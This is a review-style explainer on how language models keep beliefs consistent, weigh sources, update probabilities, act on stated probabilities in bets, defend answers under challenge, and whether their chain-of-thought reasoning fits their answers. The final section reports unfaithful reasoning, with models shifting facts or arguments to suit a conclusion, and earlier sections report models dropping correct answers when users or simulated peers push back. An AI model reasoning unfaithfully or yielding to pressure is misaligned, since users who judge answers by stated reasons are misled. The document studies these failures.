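# Consistency of beliefs and trust in sources in language model outputs

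## What consistent beliefs and consistent trust require

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots, search assistants and research tools run on these models, and people ask them factual questions. Often the system first fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer then depends partly on the model's training and partly on the documents, which may contradict each other. Researchers have tested whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, whether its stated reasons match its answers, and whether it gives equal weight to sources that deserve it.

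Suppose a user asks whether the ferry to a small island runs on Sundays. The system fetches three web pages. Two travel sites list a Sunday sailing, but the island's newspaper reports that the Sunday service has ended. The model answers that the ferry runs on Sundays, and the reason it gives is that two pages agree.

The model's other answers ought to agree with this one. If a user asks in a new conversation which days have no ferry and the reply includes Sunday, at least one of the two answers is false. The model ought to give a *faithful reason*, meaning a stated reason that did influence the answer. If it cites the agreement between the two travel pages but still answers yes after someone deletes both, that agreement probably had little influence. The model also ought to give equal weight to pages that have been right equally often. If it believes the travel sites when they list a sailing,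 but believes the newspaper when the two sides swap claims, it is following the claim and ignoring the source.

A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a model that always repeats the first page in its input might truthfully give "the first page lists a sailing" as its reason, but its trust would depend only on the order of the pages.

### What counts as a belief

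Judging whether a model's beliefs are consistent requires a definition of "belief" that can apply to a program. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, coins the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment about consciousness. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently outputs that claim, or an equivalent, when asked directly. It should also output text that fits the claim when the claim bears on another question, rarely deny it, and draw the obvious inferences from it. These tendencies should stay fairly stable until new evidence arrives.

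By that standard a model can believe* one thing and have no settled belief* about another. Schwitzgebel finds that models answer questions about Paris very consistently. But when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first said iron, then counted along the row and ended with cobalt. A model's *belief* here is what it reliably asserts, or assigns probability to, when people ask in different ways. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similarly modest usage by comparison with animals, since people ascribe beliefs to animals without assuming those beliefs are exactly like human ones. Some researchers look inside the model instead. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation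 must meet to count as belief-like.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) based a test on Schwitzgebel's condition about direct questions, treating a model's yes-or-no answers as its beliefs. They also stated the main objection to this approach, which is that question answering is "a narrow window" on belief and consistency there may not carry over to other settings. A model might answer a question one way and act on the opposite assumption when making a decision.

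Smolin and Wilder (2026) answer part of this objection in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They inferred a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. So a capable model's answer to a question helps predict its behaviour beyond that question, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no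 unknown.

In another of their experiments, two mid-range models reasoned about the same case several times and then gave probabilities. About half of the variation in those probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Part of what looks like a model's belief is therefore specific to the particular conversation.

### Coherence

A set of answers or probabilities is *coherent* if all of them can hold together under logic and the rules of probability. Ward and colleagues test logical coherence with triples of statements, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". A model that answers yes to the first two and no to the third is incoherent. If it answers no to either of the first two, the triple does not count, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the model's answers. A stated relation like this between answers is a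 *consistency rule*, and engineers can use such rules to correct answers as well as to test them.

Probabilities can clash in the same way. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a 70% probability to a claim having support and a 60% probability to the same claim lacking support. Exactly one of these two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%. The traditional way to show the harm is a bet with two tickets, each of which pays 1 euro if its statement is true. A bettor who took the probabilities as fair prices would pay 1.30 euros for the pair and collect 1 euro, whatever the facts. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

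Li, He and Li found such failures in 196 of the 480 pairs of questions they put to Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. In each pair, they asked whether a label applied and whether it did not, and in those 196 the model favoured "no" both times. They read the answers from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The probabilities for the two questions should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.29 on average. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.12. Some of the measured incoherence therefore depends on how the experimenter reads the belief.

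It also matters whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask for the probabilities of related events both in separate chats and in one chat, and treat the single chat as the weaker test. In a single chat, the model can see its earlier figures and make the later ones fit.

A model's reported probabilities may be coherent and still not match its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats coherence and agreement with choices as separate questions, because a decision maker can report its beliefs truthfully even when they break the rules of probability.

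### Where a model's information comes from

A model draws on information stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training, and on information supplied with the question. Under the second kind, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists the user's instructions, retrieved documents and the output of tools such as calculators or search engines. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training.

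A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *MillStone* (2025), also includes conflicts within the training, which show up when different prompts produce different answers. The ferry question could involve all of these kinds of conflict. The newspaper contradicts the travel sites, and both may contradict an old timetable from the model's training. The training text may also have included a summer timetable and a winter one, with no clear sign of which applied.

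Changing facts and false documents both make consistency harder. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a model would resist persuasion by the text it was given. Yet changeable facts are the ones for which an up-to-date document helps most. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models performed worse whenever a task required knowledge and the instructions called for an answer that contradicted their training. Models do not always favor their training, however. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reports that they resolve such conflicts inconsistently.

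A well-supported belief should survive a weak report, so a model is not necessarily at fault for keeping an earlier answer. Telling reasonable resistance from unequal treatment requires knowing how far a report should move the answer.

### How far one report should move an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives an exact revised probability from the probability before the report, or *prior*, and the reliability of the source. The arithmetic is easiest in *log-odds*. If a claim has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it, and positive above it.

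Take a source that is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. It will report "yes" with probability r if the claim is true and with probability 1 − r if the claim is false. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r), and on the log scale multiplying becomes adding:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(r/(1 − r))

Suppose that, from its training, the model assigns a 30% probability to a ferry running on Sunday, and a travel site that is right 80% of the time lists a Sunday sailing. The prior log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The listing adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which brings the total to 0.54, or a probability of 63%.

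If the prior is instead 70%, perhaps because the question concerns a busier island, the log-odds start at +0.85. The report adds the same 1.39, which gives 2.23, or a probability of 90%.

*Source weight* is how far a report moves a model's answer. Measured in log-odds, it is 1.39 in both cases. The answer moved by 33 percentage points in the first case and 20 in the second, so an experimenter who measured only percentage points could mistake equal treatment for bias. Consistent trust means the same shift in log-odds for equally reliable sources, but the conclusions can still differ. A traveller who wants to be 75% sure before driving to the harbour should stay at home in the first case and set out in the second, although the model gave the travel site the same weight in both.

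*Calibrated trust* also requires the shift to match how often the source is right. The evidence for this is the source's *track record*, the share of its earlier reports that proved correct. A source that is right 60% of the time should produce a shift of 0.41, one that is right 95% of the time a shift of 2.94, and one that is right half the time no shift. The shift has to be measured from changes in the model's answers, because a model may correctly name the better source and then not use that information when it answers. For this reason, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measure the naming and the use separately in *What Counts as Evidence?*.

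The log-odds from further reports can be added together only if the reports are independent. If the second travel site checked the timetable itself and is also right 80% of the time, it adds another 1.39 and raises the 30% case from 63% to 87%. If it copied the first site, it adds nothing, and the answer should stay at 63%. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of messenger a relay, meaning one that faithfully passes on an observation without making a new one.

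If the newspaper is also right 80% of the time, its report against the Sunday ferry subtracts 1.39. With two independent travel sites, the model should end at 63%, and "yes" is the better guess. With one site and its copy, it should end back at 30%, and "no" is the better guess. The three pages could be word for word the same in both cases. The better guess depends on where the second travel site got its information, which its page may not reveal.

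The formula covers a simple case, in which the source errs equally often in both directions and independent sources do not tend to make their mistakes together. A question with four possible answers needs a slightly longer formula, because a source can be wrong in three ways.

The same estimate of a quantity can rest on little evidence or on a lot, and this affects how far new evidence should move it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no preference among possible biases predicts heads with probability 50% after seeing either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. One more head raises the prediction to 60% in the first case but only 51% in the second. In experiments with nine models, the weight the models gave to evidence depended on its form. A written-out record of 64 tosses and a summary of its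 counts are the same evidence, but the models gave the record as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. When the models first wrote the counts down in a reasoning step, they gave both forms the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, close to the correct 64.

Current models can often do the arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities in invented problems that supplied all the necessary numbers. Web pages seldom come with a figure for their reliability, so the harder part of the ferry question is probably deciding that the travel site deserves 80%, and reaching the same figure next time.

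### Consistent and still wrong

A model's answers can be consistent but false. For example, a model breaks no rule of logic if it answers that whales are fish, that all fish have gills and that whales have gills. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and call predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. They found that models that were accurate on single questions could still be inconsistent. One model scored about 90% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They then looked at triples in which the first sentence implied the second and the second contradicted the third, which meant that the first had to contradict the third. The model failed to draw that conclusion in about 46% of these triples.

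If a model's answers cannot all be true, at least one is false, so coherence checks can show that a model has made an error even when nobody has an answer key. Passing these checks proves much less, because false answers can also be consistent with one another.

Trust can also be consistent but wrong. Suppose a model adds 1.39 to its log-odds for every report from a certain site, regardless of the topic or the model's prior, and the site is right only 60% of the time. The model treats the site consistently, but it moves from 30% to 63% on a report that justifies only 39%. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, looked for this type of error using biological experiments instead of web pages. They revealed up to 16 results one at a time, recorded the change in log-odds after each, and compared the changes with how often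 the hypotheses turned out to have support. The models usually moved in the right direction, but too far. Further training that rewarded accurate probabilities brought one model's shifts closest to the right size.

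## Whether models bet on, defend and revise their stated beliefs

A model that gives an event a 70% probability should act as though the event is more likely than not. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this on seven models from 2024 and 2025. They gave the models new evidence to see whether the models updated their probabilities correctly, offered them bets, and disputed their answers.

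The researchers measured confidence in three ways because there is no agreed best method. The quickest was to ask the model for a single letter, T or F, and compare the probabilities it gave the two letters as its next word. They also asked models to write out a probability. For the three models with publicly downloadable parameters, they sometimes asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the answer matched the model's default answer.

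### Revising a probability

The revision task used 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset, with measurements such as age, glucose level and number of pregnancies. Pal and colleagues split each patient's measurements at random into two groups. They showed the model one group and took its probability of diabetes, the prior. Then they showed it the other group and took a new probability, the posterior. They also asked how likely the second group of measurements would be if the patient had diabetes, and how likely if not. Bayes' rule combines these answers into the posterior that the model should have reached:

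expected posterior = L₁p / (L₁p + L₀(1 − p))

Here p is the prior, L₁ is the likelihood of the new measurements with diabetes, and L₀ is their likelihood without it. Suppose a model gives a prior of 40% and likelihoods of 30% and 10%. Its posterior should be 0.12/(0.12 + 0.06), or 67%. If it answers 90%, its answer is 23 percentage points higher than its own figures imply.

The average squared gap was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 24 points for Llama and 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. The paper's abstract reports an average difference of up to 30%. These figures may be compatible, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight, which makes the square-root figures higher than a plain average.

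The gap alone doesn't show whether a model revised its belief badly or gave poor likelihoods, but the real diagnoses help distinguish the two. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior calculated with Bayes' rule predicted the diagnosis better than the posterior the model gave. For the same six models, even the prior, given after seeing only some of a patient's measurements, predicted the diagnosis better than the posterior they gave after seeing all of them.

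All of these probabilities came from one-letter answers, because the models often refused to write out a probability of disease. Filbry, Melo and Gal found that models broke Bayes' rule mainly when they answered without reasoning, so the diabetes result probably applies more to quick answers than to answers reached by reasoning.

### Betting on a probability

For the bets, Pal and colleagues used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts of future events. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first obtained the model's own probability, then told it that the market probability was 45.4%, gave it an imaginary $100, and asked for a bet.

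A model should bet on "yes" if its probability is above the market's and on "no" if it is below. A model that says 30% should bet on "no". How much it should stake depends on its goal. To maximise its expected winnings, it should stake everything. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, a goal that penalises heavy losses, it should stake the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q), known as the Kelly bet, where p is its own probability for the side it backs and q is the market's. Under this rule, a model that puts "yes" at 55.4% should stake $18.30.

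Each model chose the side its own probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, whichever goal and confidence measure the researchers used. Choosing sides at random would give about 50%, and the two GPT models often did worse. Under the logarithmic goal, most models also chose poor amounts. On average, their bets were further from the right bet than if they had never bet or had treated every question as a 50–50 guess.

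The stronger models could work out such bets. In a practice task with a fair coin, the market's probability of heads was 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amount each time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever backed the wrong side. The printed practice prompt wrongly gives $13.30 as the Kelly bet for someone who puts "yes" at 15% when the market's probability is 25%. The formula gives $40 on "no". This error might mislead a model about how much to bet, but not about which side to back.

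A sensible bettor might also treat the market's forecast as evidence. The researchers write that they described the market as fair, although they call it inefficient in the prompt they print. Either way, deference to the market cannot explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that moves halfway from 30% towards the market's 45.4% would estimate 37.7%, so it should still bet on "no", but bet less.

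The bets were repeatable, since the models' choices of side under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90. Random variation therefore seems unlikely to explain why the bets disagreed with the probabilities, although a model whose probability is close to the market's could easily land on either side. The models may have bet on a different estimate from the one the researchers had measured. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate and let it reason first, whereas the one-letter test allowed no reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mismatch also appeared with written probabilities, which followed an analysis.

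These results seem to conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder, who could predict the decisions of highly capable models from a single inferred degree of belief. They used different models and tasks, and their test was also more forgiving in one respect, because it checked whether the predictions put cases in the right order. If a model's written probabilities were always 15 points lower than the ones it acts on, the order would still be perfect. But the model would appear to bet on the wrong side whenever the market's probability fell between the written probability and the one it acted on.

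### Defending an answer

When a user disputes an answer, a model should give up a doubtful answer more readily than a confident one. Suppose users who object to a yes-or-no answer are right 80% of the time, so that under the log-odds formula an objection subtracts 1.39 from the answer's log-odds. The model should then keep an answer it held at 95%, which falls to 83%, but switch from one it held at 60%, which falls to 27%.

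Pal and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to keep answers they are more confident in. They used science questions, school mathematics problems, short factual questions and questions about the output of computer code. After the model answered, they replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether it kept its answer. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, calculated the share kept in each group, and measured how closely the groups' ranking by confidence matched their ranking by share kept. A score of +1 means that the share kept rose with each step up in confidence, and −1 means that it fell with each step. The score doesn't depend on how often the model keeps its answers overall.

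The table gives the scores based on one-letter answers, with the average over the four sets of questions. The last two columns show how often each model kept answers that were originally right or wrong.

| Model | Average score | Lowest set | Highest set | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | −0.89 (facts) | 0.99 (mathematics) | 50% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.22 (facts) | 1.00 (science) | 51% | 33% |
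| Mistral Small | 0.42 | −0.47 (science) | 1.00 (mathematics) | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.76 (facts) | 0.90 (science) | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.76 (science) | 0.96 (facts) | 69% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | −0.17 (science) | 0.75 (facts) | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.40 (code) | 0.74 (facts) | 67% | 52% |

The GPT models did best here, although they did badly at betting. Llama's results ranged from nearly perfect on mathematics to nearly the reverse on factual questions, where it gave up its most confident answers most readily. A good score in one subject is therefore a poor guide to the score in another. Each score is also based on only ten points, so small differences may be due to chance.

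Llama's score on factual questions was −0.89 with one-letter answers, but +0.64 when the researchers measured confidence as the share of repeated answers that agreed. Llama's responses to the challenges could therefore look perverse or fairly sensible, depending on how confidence is measured.

A model with a high score can still keep most of its wrong answers. GPT-4o mini had the best average score but kept 61% of its wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half as well and kept only 27%. However, the 27% is an average that includes mathematics, where Gemini made only about 20 mistakes.

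Stronger wording didn't consistently make the models back down more often. Mistral kept 73% of its correct answers when asked if it was sure, but only 51% after a polite request to reconsider. Telling Llama to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about doubtful ones raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.75 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but only from 0.04 to 0.14 with one-letter answers.

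The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a set of numbers to its internal state as it writes. These numbers were the average difference in internal state between cases where the model kept its answer and cases where it switched. On the science questions, steering raised Mistral's score from −0.47 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56.

### Whether accuracy or calibration predicts consistency

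Developers usually test models on fixed sets of questions, so it would be convenient if those results also predicted consistency. Pal and colleagues compared their measures with accuracy and with calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will happen.

For the diabetes task, both predicted consistency very well, each with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order of models. Part of this correlation may arise because the measures of consistency and accuracy both use the model's posterior, so an erratic posterior makes both worse.

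The correlation between models' accuracy and how closely their bets matched their own probabilities ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on the goal and the confidence measure. The correlation with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. The negative values appeared with one-letter answers and mean that better-calibrated models tended to bet further from their own probabilities. With seven models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and all the betting correlations were well below that. For the defence of answers, the correlations with accuracy and calibration were between 0.16 and 0.55. Whether a model will act on its probabilities probably has to be tested directly.

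### How many observations a belief is worth

The experiments so far compare a model's behaviour with the probability it reports. But the same probability can deserve different responses to new evidence, as the coin example from *Same Answer, Different Future* showed. Li and colleagues use an ideal observer who starts with every possible bias of the coin equally likely. After seeing k heads in n tosses, this observer predicts heads with probability

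(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of heads and 2 to the number of tosses has the same effect as starting with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. One head in two tosses gives 2/4 and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, both of which equal one half. One more head raises these to 3/5 and 22/43, the 60% and 51% of the earlier example. The first estimate changes more because it was based on only two tosses, while the second was based on forty.

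To find out how much evidence stands behind a model's prediction, the researchers gave it some information about a coin and then showed it new tosses, usually sixteen. They varied the share of heads in the original information, π, and in the new tosses, κ. Then they fitted a straight-line formula to the model's final predictions:

prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

The number a shows how strongly the prediction still depends on the old information, S shows how strongly it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. The weight of the old belief, measured in new observations, is

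w = m · a/S

where m is the number of new tosses. For the ideal observer after 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20. The weight is then 16 × 64/16, or exactly 64. If a model had a = 0.5 and S = 0.4, its old belief would be worth only 20 tosses. Using the ratio has a practical advantage. Some models avoid extreme probabilities and give answers that are all too close to 50%. This shrinks a and S by the same factor, so w stays the same.

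The earlier ranges for 64 tosses, 20 to 53 for a written-out record and 9 to 151 for a summary, come from this measure. The weight also depended on the question. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-32B gave the record a weight of 24 and the summary 128. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it gave the record 53 and the summary 42. An ideal observer would give both formats a weight of 64 for either question. Larger models did not come closer to this ideal, and the largest, Qwen3.5-397B, gave weights between 9 and 27.

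In a simpler comparison that needs no formula, the researchers picked records and summaries of 64 tosses after which a model gave nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. In Qwen3-32B, both moved about equally.

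Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the answer again from the text each time they respond, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. The layout of the text would then affect how much the evidence counts. When the researchers put the sixteen new tosses on the same line as the old record instead of on a new line, the new tosses had almost no effect on some models' answers.

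The effect of reasoning supports this explanation. The nearly correct weights of 58 to 67 came from three models that wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among three newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude always reasons before answering, so it may also have got its good result by writing out the counts.

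The explanation is still partly conjecture. Before running their larger models, the researchers made predictions based on the smaller ones. Predictions about what determines the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form it would take held in only three of eight.

If models depend this much on the text in their context, they should have trouble keeping a choice they never write down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* with a version of twenty questions. The model secretly chose one of ten numbers or one of ten named things, and another model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what it had chosen, so that its answer never appeared in the real game.

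In almost every game, the model's choice changed at least once. GPT-4o named a different number after 43% of turns and a different thing after 23%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number after every turn, but a different thing after only 12% of turns. The other player might never notice a switch from a polar bear to a panda, for example, because the model's earlier answers may fit both animals. A second AI system checked GPT-4o's games and found no contradictions in its answers.

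Luo and colleagues found that a model's arbitrary choice, such as a secret number, stayed the same if it appeared in the conversation. Further training also reduced how much the choice drifted. However, a model can draw on its training each time it answers a factual question about Paris, but it can't use that training to recall which secret number it picked.

### Ordinary factual questions

Coin tosses are useful because the correct weight is known exactly. All the evidence is in the text, each toss is independent, and the model has no earlier knowledge of the coin. A typical factual question has none of these properties. Nobody can say how many observations a model's belief about the capital of France should be worth, so figures such as 20 or 151 don't carry over. The effect of how the evidence is presented may well carry over. A chatbot that replaces a long conversation with a summary,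 or a search system that replaces ten reviews with their average, could change how easily later evidence moves the answer. Li and colleagues warn about summaries for this reason, but they did not test retrieved documents. Writing out the counts also helps less when the evidence is two newspaper articles and a blog post.

The market questions are closer to ordinary use because they concern real events. But nobody knew the answers yet, so the models had little reason to hold firm beliefs about them. The betting results are therefore most relevant to other uncertain decisions, such as whether to buy insurance or order another medical test, and are weaker evidence of how models act on beliefs about settled facts.

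A model that consistently answers a question correctly may still change its answer when other AI systems disagree. In a preliminary test for *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they showed the model a discussion in which other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 34%.

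They suspected that a belief would hold up better if the model also knew related facts. For each of 2,000 facts they wrote about eight neighbouring questions, and human experts checked them. If the fact is that Queen Emma co-founded a hospital in Hawaii, one neighbouring question asks whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital there. The score for a fact is

(share of correct answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions)

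The geometric mean of eight shares is the eighth root of their product, so one low-scoring neighbour lowers it sharply. If seven neighbours score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the geometric mean is 0.68. The score measures correctness, so it requires an answer key, unlike the coherence checks described earlier.

In the hospital example, the model did not hold its stated belief consistently. It named Queen Emma every time it was asked who co-founded the hospital with the king, but denied that she was remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. After reading another system's true statement that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, it answered that Victoria had co-founded the hospital, although nothing in the added text connected her with Hawaii.

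In their main test, Xu and colleagues used only facts that a model had answered correctly every time. They compared the 35% of these facts that had the highest scores with the 35% that had the lowest. When one simulated peer supplied misleading material, accuracy fell by 16% on high-scoring facts and 26% on low-scoring facts for Qwen2.5-32B, by 18% and 29% for Qwen3-30B, and by 19% and 28% for OLMo2-32B. For a version of Qwen3 trained to reason, accuracy fell by 11% and 23%. The gap also appeared when the researchers attributed misleading text to sources such as blogs or academic papers, and it did not consistently shrink in larger models.

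Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually reduced the effect of misleading text. For Qwen3-30B, it reduced the loss on low-scoring facts from 29% to 16%. Reasoning before the first answer was less reliable, and increased Qwen2.5's loss on these facts from 26% to 32%. Reasoning helped in the coin experiments because the model could count, but with misleading text it may let the model elaborate further on the wrong idea.

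A simpler explanation for the difference between high- and low-scoring facts is that the high-scoring ones are better known. Another AI system rated how well known each fact was on a ten-point scale, and the typical high-scoring fact got about 7 and the typical low-scoring fact about 4. The high-scoring facts were also easier. A model has probably read more about famous facts, which would help it both answer the neighbouring questions and resist misleading text. The score would then predict resistance even if the related beliefs did not support each other. The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. With six simulated peers who all gave the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B still got 62% of low-scoring facts and 81% of high-scoring ones right, far more than the 34% in the preliminary test.

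*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) compares beliefs that a model holds with nearly equal probability. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure this, the researchers trained small classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They applied these classifiers to sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a belief and x is another statement that the model does not reject. The stability of P is the share of statements x for which the probability of P stays above the model's threshold for belief.

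They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and disputed each one three times in a conversation. They tested 12 open models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, giving 36 combinations of model and topic. In 30 of these, the model's probability moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, about 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge in the typical model. Once the researchers allowed for chance, only 11 of the 36 differences were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below.

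Matching the probabilities rules out that the models were less sure of the less stable beliefs at the start, but not that the facts differed in how familiar they were. The measure of movement counts both increases and decreases in confidence, so it cannot show how often a challenge persuaded the model. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that the model kept after every correction would also count as highly stable.

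## Whether the reasons a model gives fit its answers

Many models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. A user who can't check an answer may judge it by its chain of thought, so it matters whether that text gives the real reasons for the answer.

Suppose a user asks which of two novels is longer. The model's reasons may contradict each other, as when it says a novel has 800 pages in one conversation and 600 in another. A reason may also have had no effect on the answer, as when the model cites page counts but would have named the same novel whatever they were. Or the model may change its standard of evidence to suit the conclusion, for example by counting the appendices only in the novel it calls longer. Each explanation can look sensible on its own, so researchers compare answers to related questions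 to find these failures.

### Asking the question in both directions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and, in separate conversations, "Is Y larger than X?" The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. They wrote 4,834 such pairs on subjects such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the location of cities, and chose obscure items to make the questions harder. They asked each question ten times and told the models to think step by step.

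A plain factual error does not make a model answer yes to both questions. If it wrongly believes that Lota, in Chile, is larger than Buffalo, New York, it will say yes when asked if Lota is larger and no when asked if Buffalo is. Both answers are wrong, but they fit together. The researchers therefore looked for pairs in which the model did much better on one question than on the other. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

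- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- Across the whole group of similar questions, such as all those asking if one book is shorter than another, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this lean.

For example, a model might say yes all ten times when yes is correct, and five times out of ten when no is correct. Its accuracy is 100% on one question and 50% on the other, which just meets the first condition. Random guessing would also meet this condition in about 4% of pairs, but the guesses would not favor either answer across the group, so the second condition would exclude nearly all of these cases.

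Ambiguous questions are harder to exclude. For example, the area of the city of Mérida depends on which boundary a source uses. The researchers removed ambiguous pairs with an AI filter, which they improved over five rounds of reading the questions themselves. The rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions and fell to between 0.04% and 13.5%, so ambiguity probably caused much of the original effect.

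The table shows the models with the most unfaithful pairs, except one model without chat training. The last three columns give the share of those pairs in which the model changed its facts, changed its argument, or gave the same reasoning both times but failed to reverse its answer. A pair can show more than one of these patterns.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Changed facts | Changed argument | Failed to reverse answer |
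|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.5% | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 88% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 14% | 8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.2% | 68% | 22% | 32% |

The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. Such low rates are hard to interpret because about 2% of the final pairs in a sample still seemed ambiguous to the researcher who read them. An ambiguous pair counts only if the model also answers it one-sidedly, but ambiguity could still explain many of the few cases found in these models.

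That explanation is less likely for the highest rates. In a separate set of questions about places, the researchers compared latitudes only between places at nearly the same longitude, and longitudes only between places at nearly the same latitude. Even so, 9.1% of GPT-4o mini's pairs and 4.7% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were unfaithful, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. Allowing models to answer "N/A" in the main test lowered GPT-4o mini's rate only from 13.5% to 12.8%.

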